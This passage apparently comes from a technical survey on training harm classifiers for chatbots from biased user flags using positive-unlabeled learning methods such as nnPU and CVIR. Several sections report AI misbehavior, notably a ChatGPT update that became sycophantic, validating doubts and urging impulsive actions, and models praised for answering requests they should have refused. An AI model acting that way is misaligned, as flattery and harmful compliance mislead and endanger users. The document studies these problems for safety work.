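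Overlap between safe and harmful outputs, discussed in the previous section, raises the estimate of π, while flagging obvious harms more often than subtle ones lowers it. The two errors can cancel, so a plausible estimate of π does not show that either assumption holds.

### Harms that nobody flags, and flags on safe outputs

Most methods for SAR data require e(x) > 0 for almost every harmful output, a condition known as positivity. If users flag 200 abusive replies and no medical answers, positivity fails. Medical reassurances then have a flag rate of zero, the same as recipes and train times, so the data can't be used to tell the three apart. The developer can't correct this by giving rare flags more weight, because the medical reassurances have no flags. Positivity also fails when the flags come from a safety monitor that can't detect some kind of harm.

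Flags on safe outputs break the product formula itself. If ρ(x) is the chance that someone flags a safe output x, the flag rate becomes

Pr(s = 1 | x) = e(x) · Pr(y = 1 | x) + ρ(x) · Pr(y = 0 | x).

Suppose the log contains 4,000 justified refusals and annoyed users flag 40 of them. This 1% flag rate is five times the rate for medical reassurances. A classifier trained on these flags would score refusing a dangerous request as more harmful than telling a heart patient to sleep. The method of Jain and colleagues allows for wrong flags, but it still requires the correct ones to be a representative sample of the harmful responses.

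If users flag outputs with some kind of harm less often than the average output (e < ρ), a flag is evidence against that harm. By Bayes' rule, the probability of that harm given a flag is its overall probability multiplied by e/ρ. This ratio is below 1, so a flag lowers the probability.

### How users respond to harmful outputs

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study from Anthropic, gives evidence that this reversal occurs. The researchers looked for conversations with Claude models that could lead users to form false beliefs, make value judgments that were not their own, or act in ways that did not fit their values. They call this "disempowerment potential". They ran an automated classifier on more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. Interactions with moderate or severe potential for any of the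 three problems had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than the average interaction. Interactions rated thumbs-down were therefore less likely to have this potential than rated interactions overall.

The study also separated potential harm from signs that harm had occurred. Ratings were again above average where users appeared to have adopted false beliefs, but well below average where they had acted against their own values or accepted someone else's judgments. Sharma and colleagues explain that the signs of these last two often include regret. For example, one group of users had sent AI-drafted messages in their relationships and later said things like "it wasn't me". We would expect this pattern if people give bad ratings when they notice harm. The comparison is partly circular, though, because the classifier looked for expressions of regret and so picked out users who had noticed.

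The study has other limits as a basis for estimating e(x). Users rated whole conversations, not single replies, and only some users rate anything. The study can't show how the same people would have rated a better answer, and potential for disempowerment is not the same as harm. But the pattern held in every domain the researchers examined, and it suggests that thumbs-down ratings are a poor source of flags for pleasant but misleading answers.

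OpenAI had seen a related problem in April 2025, when an update that added users' thumbs ratings to the reward signals made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic. The model validated users' doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions. In the company's early assessment, the new signal helped weaken the main signal, which had limited sycophancy, because user feedback can favor agreeable answers. OpenAI changed several things at once, so the episode doesn't isolate the effect of the ratings, but it does show that who does the flagging matters a great deal. OpenAI released the model because users in a small trial liked it, despite its expert testers' doubts, and began to withdraw it three days later.

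Users who want harmful content have even less reason to flag it. When a model helps with a crime, the user is often unlikely to complain, and the victim never sees the output. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) studied the praise and complaints that people write during conversations in two public collections of chat logs, LMSYS and WildChat. In both, the prompts that led to praise were slightly more toxic than randomly chosen prompts. When the researchers read examples, they found users praising a model for answering requests it should have refused, and encouraging it to go further.

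The same study suggests that few complaints are mistaken flags on refusals. Refusals made up about 2.5% of responses in LMSYS and under 1% in WildChat, and the proportion was about the same whether users had complained, praised or done neither, so most complaints were about unsatisfactory answers. However, Liu and colleagues used a language model to find the feedback. In a test on fully annotated conversations, it found only 36% of the user turns that contained feedback, and 39% of the turns it picked out contained none. A developer who collects written complaints this way therefore selects among them in an unknown way, after users have already chosen which responses to complain about.

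Liu and colleagues got mixed results when they used the feedback for training, and they called it a noisy signal. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) disagree in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*. They asked models to revise faulty answers with and without the user's feedback. On real conversations, feedback raised the share of problems fixed from 70% to 89% for a large model and from 26% to 53% for a small one. These figures come from an automated judge that agreed only weakly with human annotators on the real conversations (a Cohen's kappa of 0.24, where 1 is perfect agreement). But feedback also helped in tests with deliberately planted errors, where agreement was high.

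The study concerns the quality of answers in general, so it provides little direct evidence about harm. It suggests that the complaints people make are informative, but it doesn't show whether they complain about every kind of problem. Complaints also need sorting, because a model classified only 47.9% of them as applying to everyone who asked the same question. Many of the others were matters of taste, such as when a user asks for a pasta recipe and then adds that it should be vegan. These complaints would all be false positives if used as flags for harm.

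### Weighting flags when their probabilities are known

If the developer knows e(x), the bias is easy to remove. Bekker, Robberechts and Davis (2018), in *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption*, start from the fact that a flagged output with flagging probability e stands for 1/e harmful outputs on average, of which 1/e − 1 carry no flag. Their method works as follows:

1. Count every unflagged output as safe, with weight 1.
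2. Count every flagged output as harmful, with weight 1/e.
3. Add a second copy of every flagged output, labeled safe, with the negative weight 1 − 1/e.

The negative copies cancel the error made in step 1. In the chatbot log, each flagged insult counts as 5.26 harmful outputs and −4.26 safe ones. The 190 flagged insults therefore count as 1,000 harmful outputs and subtract 810 from the safe count, which is the number of abusive replies that nobody flagged. Each of the ten flagged medical answers counts as 100 harmful outputs and −99 safe ones, which recovers the 1,000 false reassurances. The total is 2,000 harmful outputs, so π is 2%. The ordinary inverse weighting of survey statistics, which has no negative copies, would not work because it requires every output to have some chance of being labeled, and safe outputs have none.

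Bekker and colleagues prove that the resulting estimate of a classifier's error is unbiased, but it can still be noisy. The number of flagged medical answers would vary by about three from one log to another by chance, and each flag counts as 100 outputs, so the estimated number of false reassurances would typically be off by about 300. The estimate will also be wrong if e is wrong. A developer who thought that users flag 2% of false reassurances, when they actually flag 1%, would estimate that there were 500 of them and put π at 1.5%.

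Developers seldom know e(x) for flags from users, but they can know it for reviews they organize themselves. Bekker and Davis's 2018 paper gives the example of a hospital that tests patients according to a protocol but records only positive results. An AI company could likewise have doctors review a random 1% of medical conversations, and e(x) would be 1% if the doctors recognized every false reassurance they read. The company should then also keep the doctors' "safe" verdicts, which would turn the task into ordinary learning with labels for both classes.

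### Learning the flagging probabilities from the data

If the flagging probabilities are unknown, the developer needs an assumption that separates e(x) from the probability of harm. Bekker and colleagues assume that flagging depends on only some of the features, the "propensity attributes", and that the developer knows which ones. Suppose the chance that a harmful output is flagged depends only on whether the conversation is medical. The flagged medical outputs are then a fair sample of all harmful medical outputs, so SCAR holds within the medical conversations, and likewise within the rest. The developer can estimate the share of harmful outputs in each group and combine the estimates.

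Each group now needs its own version of the conditions from the previous section, such as a region where every output is harmful. The insults can't serve as the anchor for medical advice. But if 400 of the medical reassurances answer people with textbook symptoms of a heart attack, and all 400 are harmful, about four will be flagged. Then e = 1%, and dividing the 0.2% flag rate of medical reassurances by 1% gives the correct 20% share of harm. This estimate is right on average but imprecise, because it depends on only about four flags.

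With many propensity attributes, the groups become too numerous and too small. Bekker and colleagues therefore fit two models at once, a classifier f(x) for harm and a model ê(x) for flagging, by expectation-maximization, a standard procedure for data with hidden values:

1. Start with a classifier that treats unflagged outputs as safe, and a first guess at the flagging probabilities.
2. For each unflagged output, calculate the probability that it is harmful but missed, f(1 − ê)/(1 − fê). For flagged outputs this probability is 1.
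3. Retrain the classifier with every output included twice, once as harmful with this probability as its weight and once as safe with the remainder.
4. Retrain the flagging model to predict flags, weighting each output by its probability of being harmful.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until both models stop changing.

The procedure can drift toward the explanation in which e(x) = 1 and every unflagged example is negative. The earlier version by Bekker and Davis counters this by shrinking the estimated flagging probabilities slightly in each round, which favors explanations with more missed positives. When the classes overlap, the later paper recommends retraining the classifier as a final step, using the negative-weight method and the estimated probabilities.

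In tests on eight datasets, the method ranked positives above negatives significantly better than two SCAR methods, KM2 and TIcE. The SCAR methods sometimes did worse than treating all unlabeled examples as negative. They are designed to label the right share of examples as positive, so if the examples they label positive come from the wrong region, they produce false positives as well as missing true positives.

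The test conditions were favorable, however. The researchers added artificial features that determined which positives received labels, and identified these features for the method. Flagging probabilities ranged from 0.2 to 0.8, far above the 0.01 for false reassurances. The researchers describe the estimated probabilities as very accurate because their mean squared error was below 0.1 on all datasets except one, but always guessing 0.5 would have given an error of at most 0.09. Many of the errors were close to zero, which is better evidence of accuracy.

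### Assuming a mathematical form

A different approach is to restrict the shape of the two functions. Furmańczyk, Mielniczuk and colleagues (2022), in *Double logistic regression approach to biased positive-unlabeled data*, assume that both are logistic:

Pr(y = 1 | x) = σ(β₀ + βᵀx) and e(x) = σ(γ₀ + γᵀx), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + exp(−t)).

The functions for harm and flagging are each an S-shaped curve along one direction in the space of features. Furmańczyk and colleagues prove that only one pair of such curves can produce a given product, so the pair can be identified without propensity attributes or an anchor set. However, the data can't show which curve describes harm and which describes flagging, because multiplying the two in either order gives the same result.

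To tell which coefficients describe harm and which describe flagging, the method assumes that the harm coefficients are larger in total size, meaning that harm depends more strongly on the features than flagging does. If this assumption is wrong, the developer mistakes a model of what users notice for a model of harm. That error would be serious for a chatbot whose users overlook bad medical advice, and the developer could not detect it from the fit to the data.

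The proof also requires knowing the flag rate across a continuous range of feature values. The chatbot example has only three categories, and a logistic function can take any value in each, so all the explanations in the table remain possible. Furmańczyk and colleagues suggest combining their approach with neural networks in future work. This raises a similar problem, because a network that can represent almost any function no longer imposes the shape that makes the answer unique.

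Rejchel, Teisseyre and Mielniczuk (2023), in *Joint empirical risk minimization for instance-dependent positive-unlabeled data*, keep the double logistic assumption and improve how the model is fitted. Their method chooses both sets of coefficients to predict the flags as well as possible. This optimization is difficult because it has many local optima, so in each round the algorithm first picks the unflagged examples that are most likely to be positive. It sets the cutoff using "spies", as Liu, Lee and colleagues did with documents. It then estimates the flagging probabilities from the selected examples and updates the classifier.

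The method matched or beat earlier ones on 20 datasets, with four ways of choosing which positives to label. Rejchel and colleagues also prove that, with enough data, its predictions become as good as those of the true model. But the theorem is about predictions of flags, which lead to correct predictions about harm only if the logistic assumption holds and the two curves have not been swapped.

### Ranking with confidence scores

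The most recent method replaces assumptions about flagging with extra information about the flagged outputs. In *AUC Maximization from Biased Positive-Unlabeled Data with Confidence*, Kumagai, Iwata and colleagues (2026) assume each flagged output has a confidence score r(x), the probability that an output with those features is harmful. The score could come from a vote among several reviewers, for example. Since the flag rate equals e(x) · Pr(y = 1 | x), dividing it by r(x) gives e(x), and the developer can again weight each flag by 1/e(x). The weight is 1/0.19, or 5.26, for an insult and 0.2/0.002, or 100, for a medical reassurance. These are the same weights as before, but the developer no longer needs to know in advance how users flag.

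The method trains a model to rank harmful outputs above safe ones by maximizing the AUC, the probability that a random harmful output scores higher than a random safe one. This objective suits rare harms, and the developer does not need to know π or c because they affect only constants in the formula. However, the model ranks outputs without estimating the probability that each is harmful.

The confidence scores don't have to be accurate, as long as they rank outputs correctly by probability of harm. Suppose reviewers report h(Pr(y = 1 | x)) instead of the true probability, where h is any increasing function. After weighting, the flagged set has a density proportional to the pool's density multiplied by h(Pr(y = 1 | x)). The best way to tell this weighted set from the pool is to sort outputs by h(Pr(y = 1 | x)), which gives the same order as sorting by the probability of harm because h is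 increasing. Reviewers can therefore be consistently too cautious or too bold, but they can't score a false reassurance below a rude joke if the false reassurance is more likely to be harmful.

Kumagai and colleagues tested the method under conditions close to the chatbot's, with only 25 to 100 flagged examples among 5,000, true shares of 5% to 20%, and c = 0.1. The table gives the average AUC, in percent, for their method, the same method with every confidence score set to 1, and PUAUC, a ranking method that assumes SCAR.

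| Data | With confidence | Confidence set to 1 | PUAUC (assumes SCAR) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 89.8 | 87.7 | 88.3 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 95.0 | 93.7 | 94.1 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 66.7 | 66.7 | 67.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 86.4 | 83.7 | 86.2 |
| Diabetes | 73.4 | 69.3 | 71.7 |
| Blood | 55.1 | 52.9 | 54.0 |
| CIFAR-10, human confidence scores | 59.9 | 60.0 | 58.1 |
| Fashion-MNIST, human confidence scores | 82.9 | 81.9 | 83.2 |

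The gain over the SCAR method is always less than two points, and there is no gain on two datasets. The scores for the first six rows also came from a classifier trained on 10,000 fully labeled examples, twice as many examples as the training set contains. A developer with that many labels could train a harm classifier directly. The two rows with human scores are more realistic.

Kumagai and colleagues suggest that language models could supply the confidence scores, but Don-Yehiya and colleagues' results are a reason for caution. They asked a strong language model to choose the better of two revisions, when only the one written with the user's feedback had fixed the problem. On real conversations, it chose correctly for 34% of the pairs written by a large model and 54% of those written by a small model. In another test, with planted errors, a model judged errors less accurately when it couldn't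 fix them without help (72%, against 88% for those it could). If harmful advice misleads the judge as well as the users, the confidence scores will be in the wrong order for the outputs that lack flags.

The method also requires positivity. If nobody flags any medical answers, reviewers have no flagged medical answers to score.

### Testing for SCAR

SAR methods are slower than SCAR methods and can be less accurate when flagging really is random. In one such comparison by Teisseyre and colleagues, a SCAR method classified 81% of CIFAR-10 images correctly and a SAR method 72%. They therefore devised a statistical test to help developers choose. It compares the flagged set with an estimate of the full set of harmful outputs:

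1. Obtain π from some other source, and calculate c from π and the flag rate.
2. Train a classifier to predict flags, and rank the unflagged outputs by its scores.
3. Combine the flagged outputs with enough of the highest-ranked unflagged ones to make up a share π of the log. This is the estimated harmful set.
4. Flag outputs in this set at random, each with probability c, and measure how much the randomly flagged outputs differ from the whole set. Repeat this a few hundred times.
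5. Reject SCAR if the real flags differ from the set more than nearly all the random ones do.

Teisseyre and colleagues recommend measuring the difference with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which compares the distributions one feature at a time. With this statistic, the test kept false rejections within the intended 5% on seven real datasets, but its ability to detect bias varied widely. When labeling depended mildly on a single feature, the test detected the bias in 24% of trials on a breast cancer dataset and in all trials on a banknote dataset. When clearer positives were mildly more likely to be labeled, it detected the bias in 95% of trials on the breast cancer data, but in only 6% on an image segment dataset and 5% on CIFAR-10, no better than chance. Failing to reject SCAR is therefore weak evidence that flagging is random.

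Whether the test can detect a type of harm that nobody flags depends on step 1. Suppose all 200 flags in the chatbot log are on abusive replies, and the developer correctly sets π at 2%. The estimated harmful set must then contain 2,000 outputs. The 1,000 insults fill half of it. False reassurances and ordinary answers all have a flag rate of zero, so the classifier chooses the other 1,000 outputs more or less arbitrarily, and about ten of them are false reassurances. Insults make up all of the flagged set but only half of the estimated set, so the test rejects SCAR. The rejection is correct, but it does not show that the missing harm is medical.

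The test is circular if the developer estimates π from the same flags with a SCAR-based method. When all 200 flags are on insults, the method gives 1%, and the estimated harmful set contains only the 1,000 insults. The flagged insults look like a random sample of that set, so the test finds no problem. When 190 flags are on insults and 10 are on medical reassurances, the method gives 1.05%, and the set contains the 1,000 insults and about 53 medical reassurances. Medical reassurances make up 5% of both this set and the flagged set, so the test again finds no problem.

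Even when the value of π comes from an outside source, a rejection can mean either that the flagging was nonrandom or that π was set too high. If the log contained only the 1,000 abusive replies and the developer had wrongly set π at 2%, the data and the test result would be the same. Teisseyre and colleagues found in their experiments that setting π too high often leads to false rejections. The developer therefore needs a reliable estimate of π, such as one from a labeled random sample of the log. In a random sample of 1,000 outputs, expert reviewers would find about ten false reassurances on average, which would reveal the unflagged type of harm without any test.

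## Training a harm classifier from flagged and unlabeled outputs

After reviewing a random sample of the log, a developer has an estimate of π and some idea of how representative the flags are, and can then train a classifier to separate harmful outputs from safe ones. Most methods assume SCAR, so this section returns to the version of the chatbot log in which people flagged 100 abusive replies and 100 false medical reassurances. The simple program again sorts the log into 1,000 insults (all abusive), 5,000 medical reassurances (1,000 of them false) and 94,000 other outputs, with π = 2% and c = 10%.

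### Treating the pool as safe

The naive method labels every unflagged output "safe" and trains an ordinary classifier. Elkan and Noto proved that this classifier ranks outputs correctly if it learns the flag probabilities accurately. But the factor c keeps every score at or below 0.10. An insult scores 0.10 and a medical reassurance 0.02. With the usual threshold of 0.5, the classifier catches no harmful outputs, yet 98% of its decisions are correct because 98% of the outputs are safe.

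In *Noisy-Pair Robust Representation Alignment for Positive-Unlabeled Learning*, Zhao, Tu and colleagues (2025) tested the naive method on images. On CIFAR-10 its accuracy was 60.5%, but its F1 score was only 2.4% because it labeled almost every image negative.

A developer who knows c can divide every score by it, or equivalently lower the threshold from 0.5 to 0.05. This works only if the scores are flag probabilities, which a simple model may be unable to represent. For example, a logistic curve can fit a probability of harm that rises from 0 to 1, but it can't fit the probability of a flag, which levels off at 0.10. Garg and colleagues show with a small example that a family of models can contain the best classifier of harm but not the best classifier of flags, so that training on flags gives the wrong scores even with unlimited data.

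Large networks have the opposite problem. Once they have memorized which outputs were flagged, they score the 1,800 unflagged harmful outputs near zero, and dividing by c doesn't correct this.

### The unbiased risk

In 2014 du Plessis, Niu and Sugiyama published a way to calculate a classifier's average loss without any safe examples. A loss is a number that measures how far a score is from the right answer. Four averages are needed:

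- F⁺ is the loss on flagged outputs when the right answer is "harmful".
- F⁻ is the loss on the same flagged outputs if the right answer were "safe".
- P⁻ is the loss on the pool if every output in it were safe.
- S⁻ is the loss on the outputs that really are safe, which the developer can't observe.

The quantity to minimize, called the risk, is

R = πF⁺ + (1 − π)S⁻.

Since a share π of the pool is harmful, and under SCAR the flagged outputs are a fair sample of that share,

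P⁻ = πF⁻ + (1 − π)S⁻, so (1 − π)S⁻ = P⁻ − πF⁻.

Substituting this into the risk removes the unobservable term:

R = πF⁺ + P⁻ − πF⁻.

The formula computes the loss as if every output in the pool were safe, then subtracts the part of that loss that comes from harmful outputs. It is the negative-weight method of Bekker and colleagues from the previous section, with the same flagging probability c for every harmful output.

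Suppose a classifier labels every insult harmful and everything else safe, and each error has a loss of 1. It labels half of the flagged outputs safe and half harmful, so F⁺ = 0.5 and F⁻ = 0.5. It labels 1% of the pool harmful, so P⁻ = 0.01. The risk is 0.01 + 0.01 − 0.01, or 1%, which is correct because the classifier's only errors are the 1,000 harmful outputs it labels safe.

Training requires a smooth loss in place of the count of errors. If the losses for the two answers always sum to 1, the risk simplifies to 2πF⁺ + P⁻ − π, and the developer can train an ordinary classifier to separate the flagged set from the pool, with a weight of 2π on the flagged set. But the optimization then has many local optima. A 2015 paper by the same three researchers showed that some other losses, including the common logistic loss, avoid this problem for linear models. The resulting method is called unbiased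 PU learning, or uPU.

The risk counts a missed harm and a false alarm equally, which may not be what a safety team wants. Blocking all medical reassurances would cause 4,000 false alarms, while allowing them all would cause 1,000 misses, so the classifier with the lowest risk allows them. A developer who considers misses worse can multiply πF⁺ by a weight. With any weight above 4, blocking the medical reassurances is the better choice.

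The formula needs both the correct π and SCAR. If 190 of the 200 flags are on insults and only 10 are on false medical reassurances, the formula gives wrong results even with the true π. It assigns 95% of the 2,000 harmful outputs, or 1,900, to insults, although the log contains only 1,000 insults. It therefore implies −900 safe insults, and it counts 100 false reassurances instead of 1,000.

### Why the estimate falls below zero

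The difference P⁻ − πF⁻ estimates the loss on safe outputs, which can't be negative. On training data, however, a flexible network can make the difference negative by giving the 200 flagged outputs very high scores, which makes F⁻ large, and the rest of the pool very low scores, which makes P⁻ small. If the loss has no upper limit, training can keep improving its objective by lowering the difference indefinitely.

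Take one batch of training data in which the pool loss P⁻ is 0.03 and the flagged loss F⁻ is 2.5. With π = 0.02, the difference is

0.03 − 0.02 × 2.5 = −0.02.

Under the logistic loss, F⁻ = 2.5 means that flagged outputs score about 0.92. Unflagged harmful outputs make up 2% of the pool, so if the network scored them the same way, they alone would contribute 0.05 to the pool's loss. The pool's total loss is only 0.03, so, sampling error aside, the network must be scoring unflagged harmful outputs lower than flagged ones, which means it has started to memorize which outputs were flagged.

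Kiryo, Niu and colleagues (2017), in *Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Non-Negative Risk Estimator*, replaced the difference with zero whenever it is negative:

R = πF⁺ + max(0, P⁻ − πF⁻).

Their method, nnPU, repeats these steps during training:

1. Draw a batch of flagged outputs and a batch from the pool, and calculate P⁻ − πF⁻.
2. If the difference is above a small negative tolerance, update the network to reduce the whole risk as usual.
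3. Otherwise, update the network to raise the difference, possibly with a smaller step.

When the difference is negative, the formula would only ignore it, but step 3 also updates the classifier. In the example batch, this update raises the scores of pool outputs and lowers those of flagged outputs, which undoes some of the memorization. The correction introduces a small bias, because the corrected estimate is sometimes higher than the unbiased one and never lower. Kiryo and colleagues prove that for a fixed classifier with some loss on safe outputs, this bias shrinks exponentially as the amount of data grows.

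Rare harms make step 3 less reliable. When π is 2%, a batch of 100 pool outputs has a 13% chance of containing no harmful output. P⁻ may then be close to zero even for an excellent classifier, while πF⁻ is still 0.05, so the method would correct for overfitting that hasn't occurred. Larger batches or a wider tolerance reduce this risk, though Kiryo and colleagues set the tolerance to zero in their experiments.

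They tested nnPU on three image and tabular datasets and one collection of newsgroup posts, with 1,000 labeled positives and π between 40% and 50%. uPU overfitted on all four datasets, but nnPU did not. nnPU also beat ordinary supervised learning from the same positives and a limited set of labeled negatives on the image and tabular datasets, and came close on the newsgroup posts. In later tests on CIFAR-10 by Zhao and colleagues, nnPU classified 87.3% of images correctly, compared with 65.5% for uPU.

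Kiryo and colleagues also tested nnPU with values of π up to 20% too low or too high. Values that were too low worsened the results more. On three of the four datasets, a value 10% or 20% too high gave the best result, probably because a larger π triggers the correction more often. In the previous section, biased flags caused a much larger error, an estimate of 1.05% instead of 2%. With that estimate, the difference in the example batch is 0.03 − 0.0105 × 2.5, or about +0.004, so the correction is never triggered and the network keeps memorizing.

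Later work has criticized the loss. *Collective Loss Function for Positive and Unlabeled Learning* (2020) argues that minimizing either risk penalizes negative examples too little. *Focused PU learning from imbalanced data* (2026) keeps the non-negative form but adapts the loss to imbalanced classes whose unlabeled positives are hard to separate from negatives, a description that fits false reassurances well.

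### Removing likely harms from the pool

Another family of methods tries to clean the pool, so that ordinary training can use what remains as safe examples. The "spies" of Liu, Lee and colleagues were an early version. Garg and colleagues' training procedure, which they call conditional value ignoring risk (CVIR), cleans the pool again in every round:

1. Score the pool with the current classifier.
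2. Set aside the fraction π with the highest scores, which is 2,000 outputs in the chatbot log.
3. Train for one round with the flagged outputs as harmful and the remaining pool as safe, giving the two sets the weights π and 1 − π.
4. Put all the outputs back and repeat.

If the unflagged harmful outputs are among those set aside, training no longer rewards the classifier for memorizing them as safe. Setting aside the right outputs depends on a good ranking early in training, before memorization begins. Garg and colleagues justify the procedure mainly for separable classes. When classes overlap, they show only that no round can increase the expected loss.

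Their full procedure, (TED)ⁿ, also estimates π. It starts with a period of naive training, because the first estimates of π are often close to 1 and would remove the whole pool. It also drops the weights in step 3, on the grounds that weights hardly affect large networks when the classes are separable. But the weights matter a great deal when the classes overlap. With them, a classifier that sees only the three categories gives a medical reassurance the correct score of 20%. Without them, the score is about 92%, and the filter blocks all 5,000.

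The table gives accuracy in percent when half of the pool was positive. Every method except (TED)ⁿ received the true π. Naive training and uPU had the further advantage of using fully labeled data to choose when to stop training.

| Data | Naive | uPU | nnPU | CVIR | (TED)ⁿ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, five classes against five | 76.9 | 76.7 | 77.2 | 82.3 | 82.7 |
| CIFAR-10, dogs against cats | 67.3 | 68.8 | 71.8 | 73.3 | 75.2 |
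| MNIST digits, 0–4 against 5–9 | 94.2 | 95.2 | 96.1 | 96.3 | 95.6 |
| IMDb film reviews | 86.1 | 85.9 | 86.2 | 87.4 | 87.6 |

On the images, cleaning the pool gained up to eight points over the naive method. On the film reviews, the only text, the best method beat the worst by less than two points. The researchers started from BERT, a language model already trained on a large body of text, so the network didn't have to learn what words mean from the PU data. A developer who fine-tunes a modern language model as a harm classifier has the same advantage.

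### Matching the expected share of harm

Dist-PU, a method from 2022, penalizes the classifier whenever its average score departs from 1 on the flagged set or from π on the pool. A correct classifier should have these averages if the classes are separable.

A classifier could satisfy both by giving every unflagged output in the chatbot log a score of about 0.02. To prevent this, Dist-PU adds a penalty on uncertain scores, which pushes each one toward 0 or 1. About 2,000 outputs must then score close to 1. The averages don't determine which 2,000, so the method relies on the network giving high scores to outputs that resemble the flagged ones. Dist-PU also trains on blends of examples, which makes the scores change smoothly from one example to another.

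The method therefore depends strongly on π. An estimate of 1% would push it to label only 1,000 outputs harmful, however many more resemble the flagged set. The penalty on uncertainty also suits medical reassurances poorly if x doesn't contain enough information to tell true ones from false ones, because the right score is then 0.2 and Dist-PU discourages such scores.

### Training without π

Chen and colleagues' variational method avoids π by asking what a classifier implies about harmful outputs. If f(x) is the classifier's estimate of the probability of harm, then by Bayes' rule harmful outputs should have the distribution

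h_f(x) = f(x)p(x) / (average of f over the pool).

The flagged set shows what the distribution h of harmful outputs really is. Training therefore brings h_f as close to h as possible, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. Minimizing the divergence is equivalent to minimizing

L(f) = log(average of f over the pool) − (average of log f over the flagged set).

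Both averages come directly from the data and don't involve π. In the three-way example, a classifier with the correct scores of 1 for insults, 0.2 for medical reassurances and 0 for other outputs has an average score of 0.02 on the pool. These scores imply that half of all harmful outputs are insults and half are medical reassurances, which matches the flags, and the loss is −3.11. A classifier that gives both kinds a score of 1 implies that only a sixth of harmful outputs are insults, and its loss is higher, at −2.81.

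Halving every score leaves the loss unchanged, because the two logarithms change by the same amount. Chen and colleagues therefore rescale the scores so that the highest is 1, which relies on the anchor-set condition. If half of the insults were lines users had requested for a play, the correct scores would be 0.5 for insults and still 0.2 for medical reassurances, but the rescaling would double both.

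When few outputs are flagged, a complex network scores harmful outputs too low if they are unlike any flagged one. The method therefore also trains on blends of a flagged and an unlabeled example, whose score must lie between those of the two. On Fashion-MNIST, with 1,000 labeled positives, blending raised accuracy from 87.2% to 91.3%. Images can be blended by averaging their pixels, but for text a developer would have to blend the network's internal representations.

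In Chen and colleagues' own tests on CIFAR-10, with animals as the negatives and 3,000 labeled positives, the method reached 89.5%, against 85.6% for nnPU and 80.6% for uPU. Part of the gap comes from errors in the estimates of π that nnPU and uPU used. On other datasets, nnPU improved when given the true value but stayed slightly behind.

The method still needs the SCAR assumption, that flagged outputs are selected completely at random from the harmful ones. Chen and colleagues prove that a mild bias in flagging does little damage, but their guarantee depends on the ratio between the highest and lowest flagging probabilities. When people flag 19% of abusive replies and 1% of false reassurances, that ratio is 19 and the guarantee puts no limit on the error rate.

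### Learning better representations

Zhao and colleagues attribute the weakness of earlier methods to the network's internal representations, the lists of numbers it converts each input into. When they plotted the representations of images, positives and negatives overlapped heavily after PU training but separated cleanly after supervised training. Good representations would make the labels easy to infer, but a network normally needs labels to learn such representations.

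The NcPU method improves both together. It makes two randomly altered versions of each image and trains the network to give similar representations to images that it currently assigns to the same class. Some of these pairs are wrong, and they do disproportionate harm. The cosine similarity of two representations, k, is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are unrelated. The usual loss is 2(1 − k), and the strength of its pull on a representation is proportional to 2√(1 − k²). A correct pair with k = 0.9 gives a pull of 0.87, while a wrong pair with k = 0 gives a pull of 2, so wrong pairs dominate the training. NcPU instead uses the loss 2√(1 − k), whose pull is √(1 + k). This gives the correct pair a pull of 1.38 and the wrong pair a pull of 1.

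The labels change gradually as training proceeds:

1. Every unlabeled image starts as a negative.
2. The method keeps an average representation for each class, and moves a running label for each image toward the class whose average is nearer.
3. If the classifier is confident that an image is negative, training uses a firm "negative" label in place of the running one.
4. If that confidence later drops, training goes back to the running label, which has continued to change in the meantime.

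Without step 3, the classifier tends toward labeling everything positive, because the data contain no examples known to be negative. In a test on CIFAR-100, leaving out step 3 reduced accuracy from 88.3% to 75.1%. When the method used firm labels but did not return to the running labels, it found fewer than 1% of the positives.

NcPU doesn't take π as an input. The table compares it with nnPU and with supervised training on full labels. The last column shows supervised training with the same representation loss added, where Zhao and colleagues tested that combination. ABCD and xBD are collections of aerial and satellite images for finding buildings damaged in disasters.

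| Data and measure (%) | nnPU | NcPU | Supervised | Supervised, same loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, accuracy | 87.3 | 97.4 | 97.0 | 98.8 |
| CIFAR-100, accuracy | 72.0 | 88.3 | 89.7 | 94.6 |
| ABCD, accuracy | 87.7 | 91.1 | 92.0 | – |
| xBD, accuracy | 82.6 | 87.6 | 88.5 | – |
| xBD, F1 | 59.7 | 64.8 | 73.3 | – |

NcPU is 1.4 points behind supervised training on CIFAR-10 and 6.3 points behind on CIFAR-100 when both use NcPU's representation loss. Part of NcPU's strength comes from that loss. Without it, supervised training does about as well as NcPU on CIFAR-10 and only slightly better on CIFAR-100. The xBD results are the most relevant to rare harms because fewer than a fifth of the test buildings were damaged, judging by the naive method's accuracy and F1 score. NcPU's accuracy on xBD is within a point of full supervision, but its F1 score, which ignores correctly classified undamaged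 buildings, is 8.5 points lower.

The representation loss also helps older methods. When Zhao and colleagues added it to uPU and supplied the true π, accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 69.4% to 97.4%, even without nnPU's correction. So on images, better representations mattered more than the choice of risk estimator. A harm classifier built on a language model starts with much better representations than these networks did, so the loss may help it less.

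It is also unclear how well NcPU would transfer to a chatbot log. Its tests cover only images. Cropping or recoloring a picture rarely changes its class, whereas changing one word in a medical answer can make it dangerous. Part of NcPU's theoretical justification also assumes the two classes are equally common.

### Starting from a language model's own labels

A developer with no flags at all could ask a language model to label the log and then correct for its mistakes. Asano, Kozuno and Baba (2025), in *Self Iterative Label Refinement via Robust Unlabeled Learning*, treat the model's verdicts as a rough division of the data into two sets. Set A contains what the model called positive and set B what it called negative. Both sets contain errors, but A has a higher share of true positives. The procedure has three steps:

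1. A language model labels every example, with a short description of the task and a few worked examples in its prompt.
2. A smaller model trains on sets A and B, with a correction for the errors in each.
3. The smaller model relabels all the data, which gives new sets A and B, and steps 2 and 3 repeat.

The correction generalizes the PU risk. Let θ_A and θ_B be the shares of positives in the two sets, and let a plus or minus sign again show which answer the loss treats as right. Then

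R = [(1 − θ_B)πA⁺ − θ_B(1 − π)A⁻ − (1 − θ_A)πB⁺ + θ_A(1 − π)B⁻] / (θ_A − θ_B).

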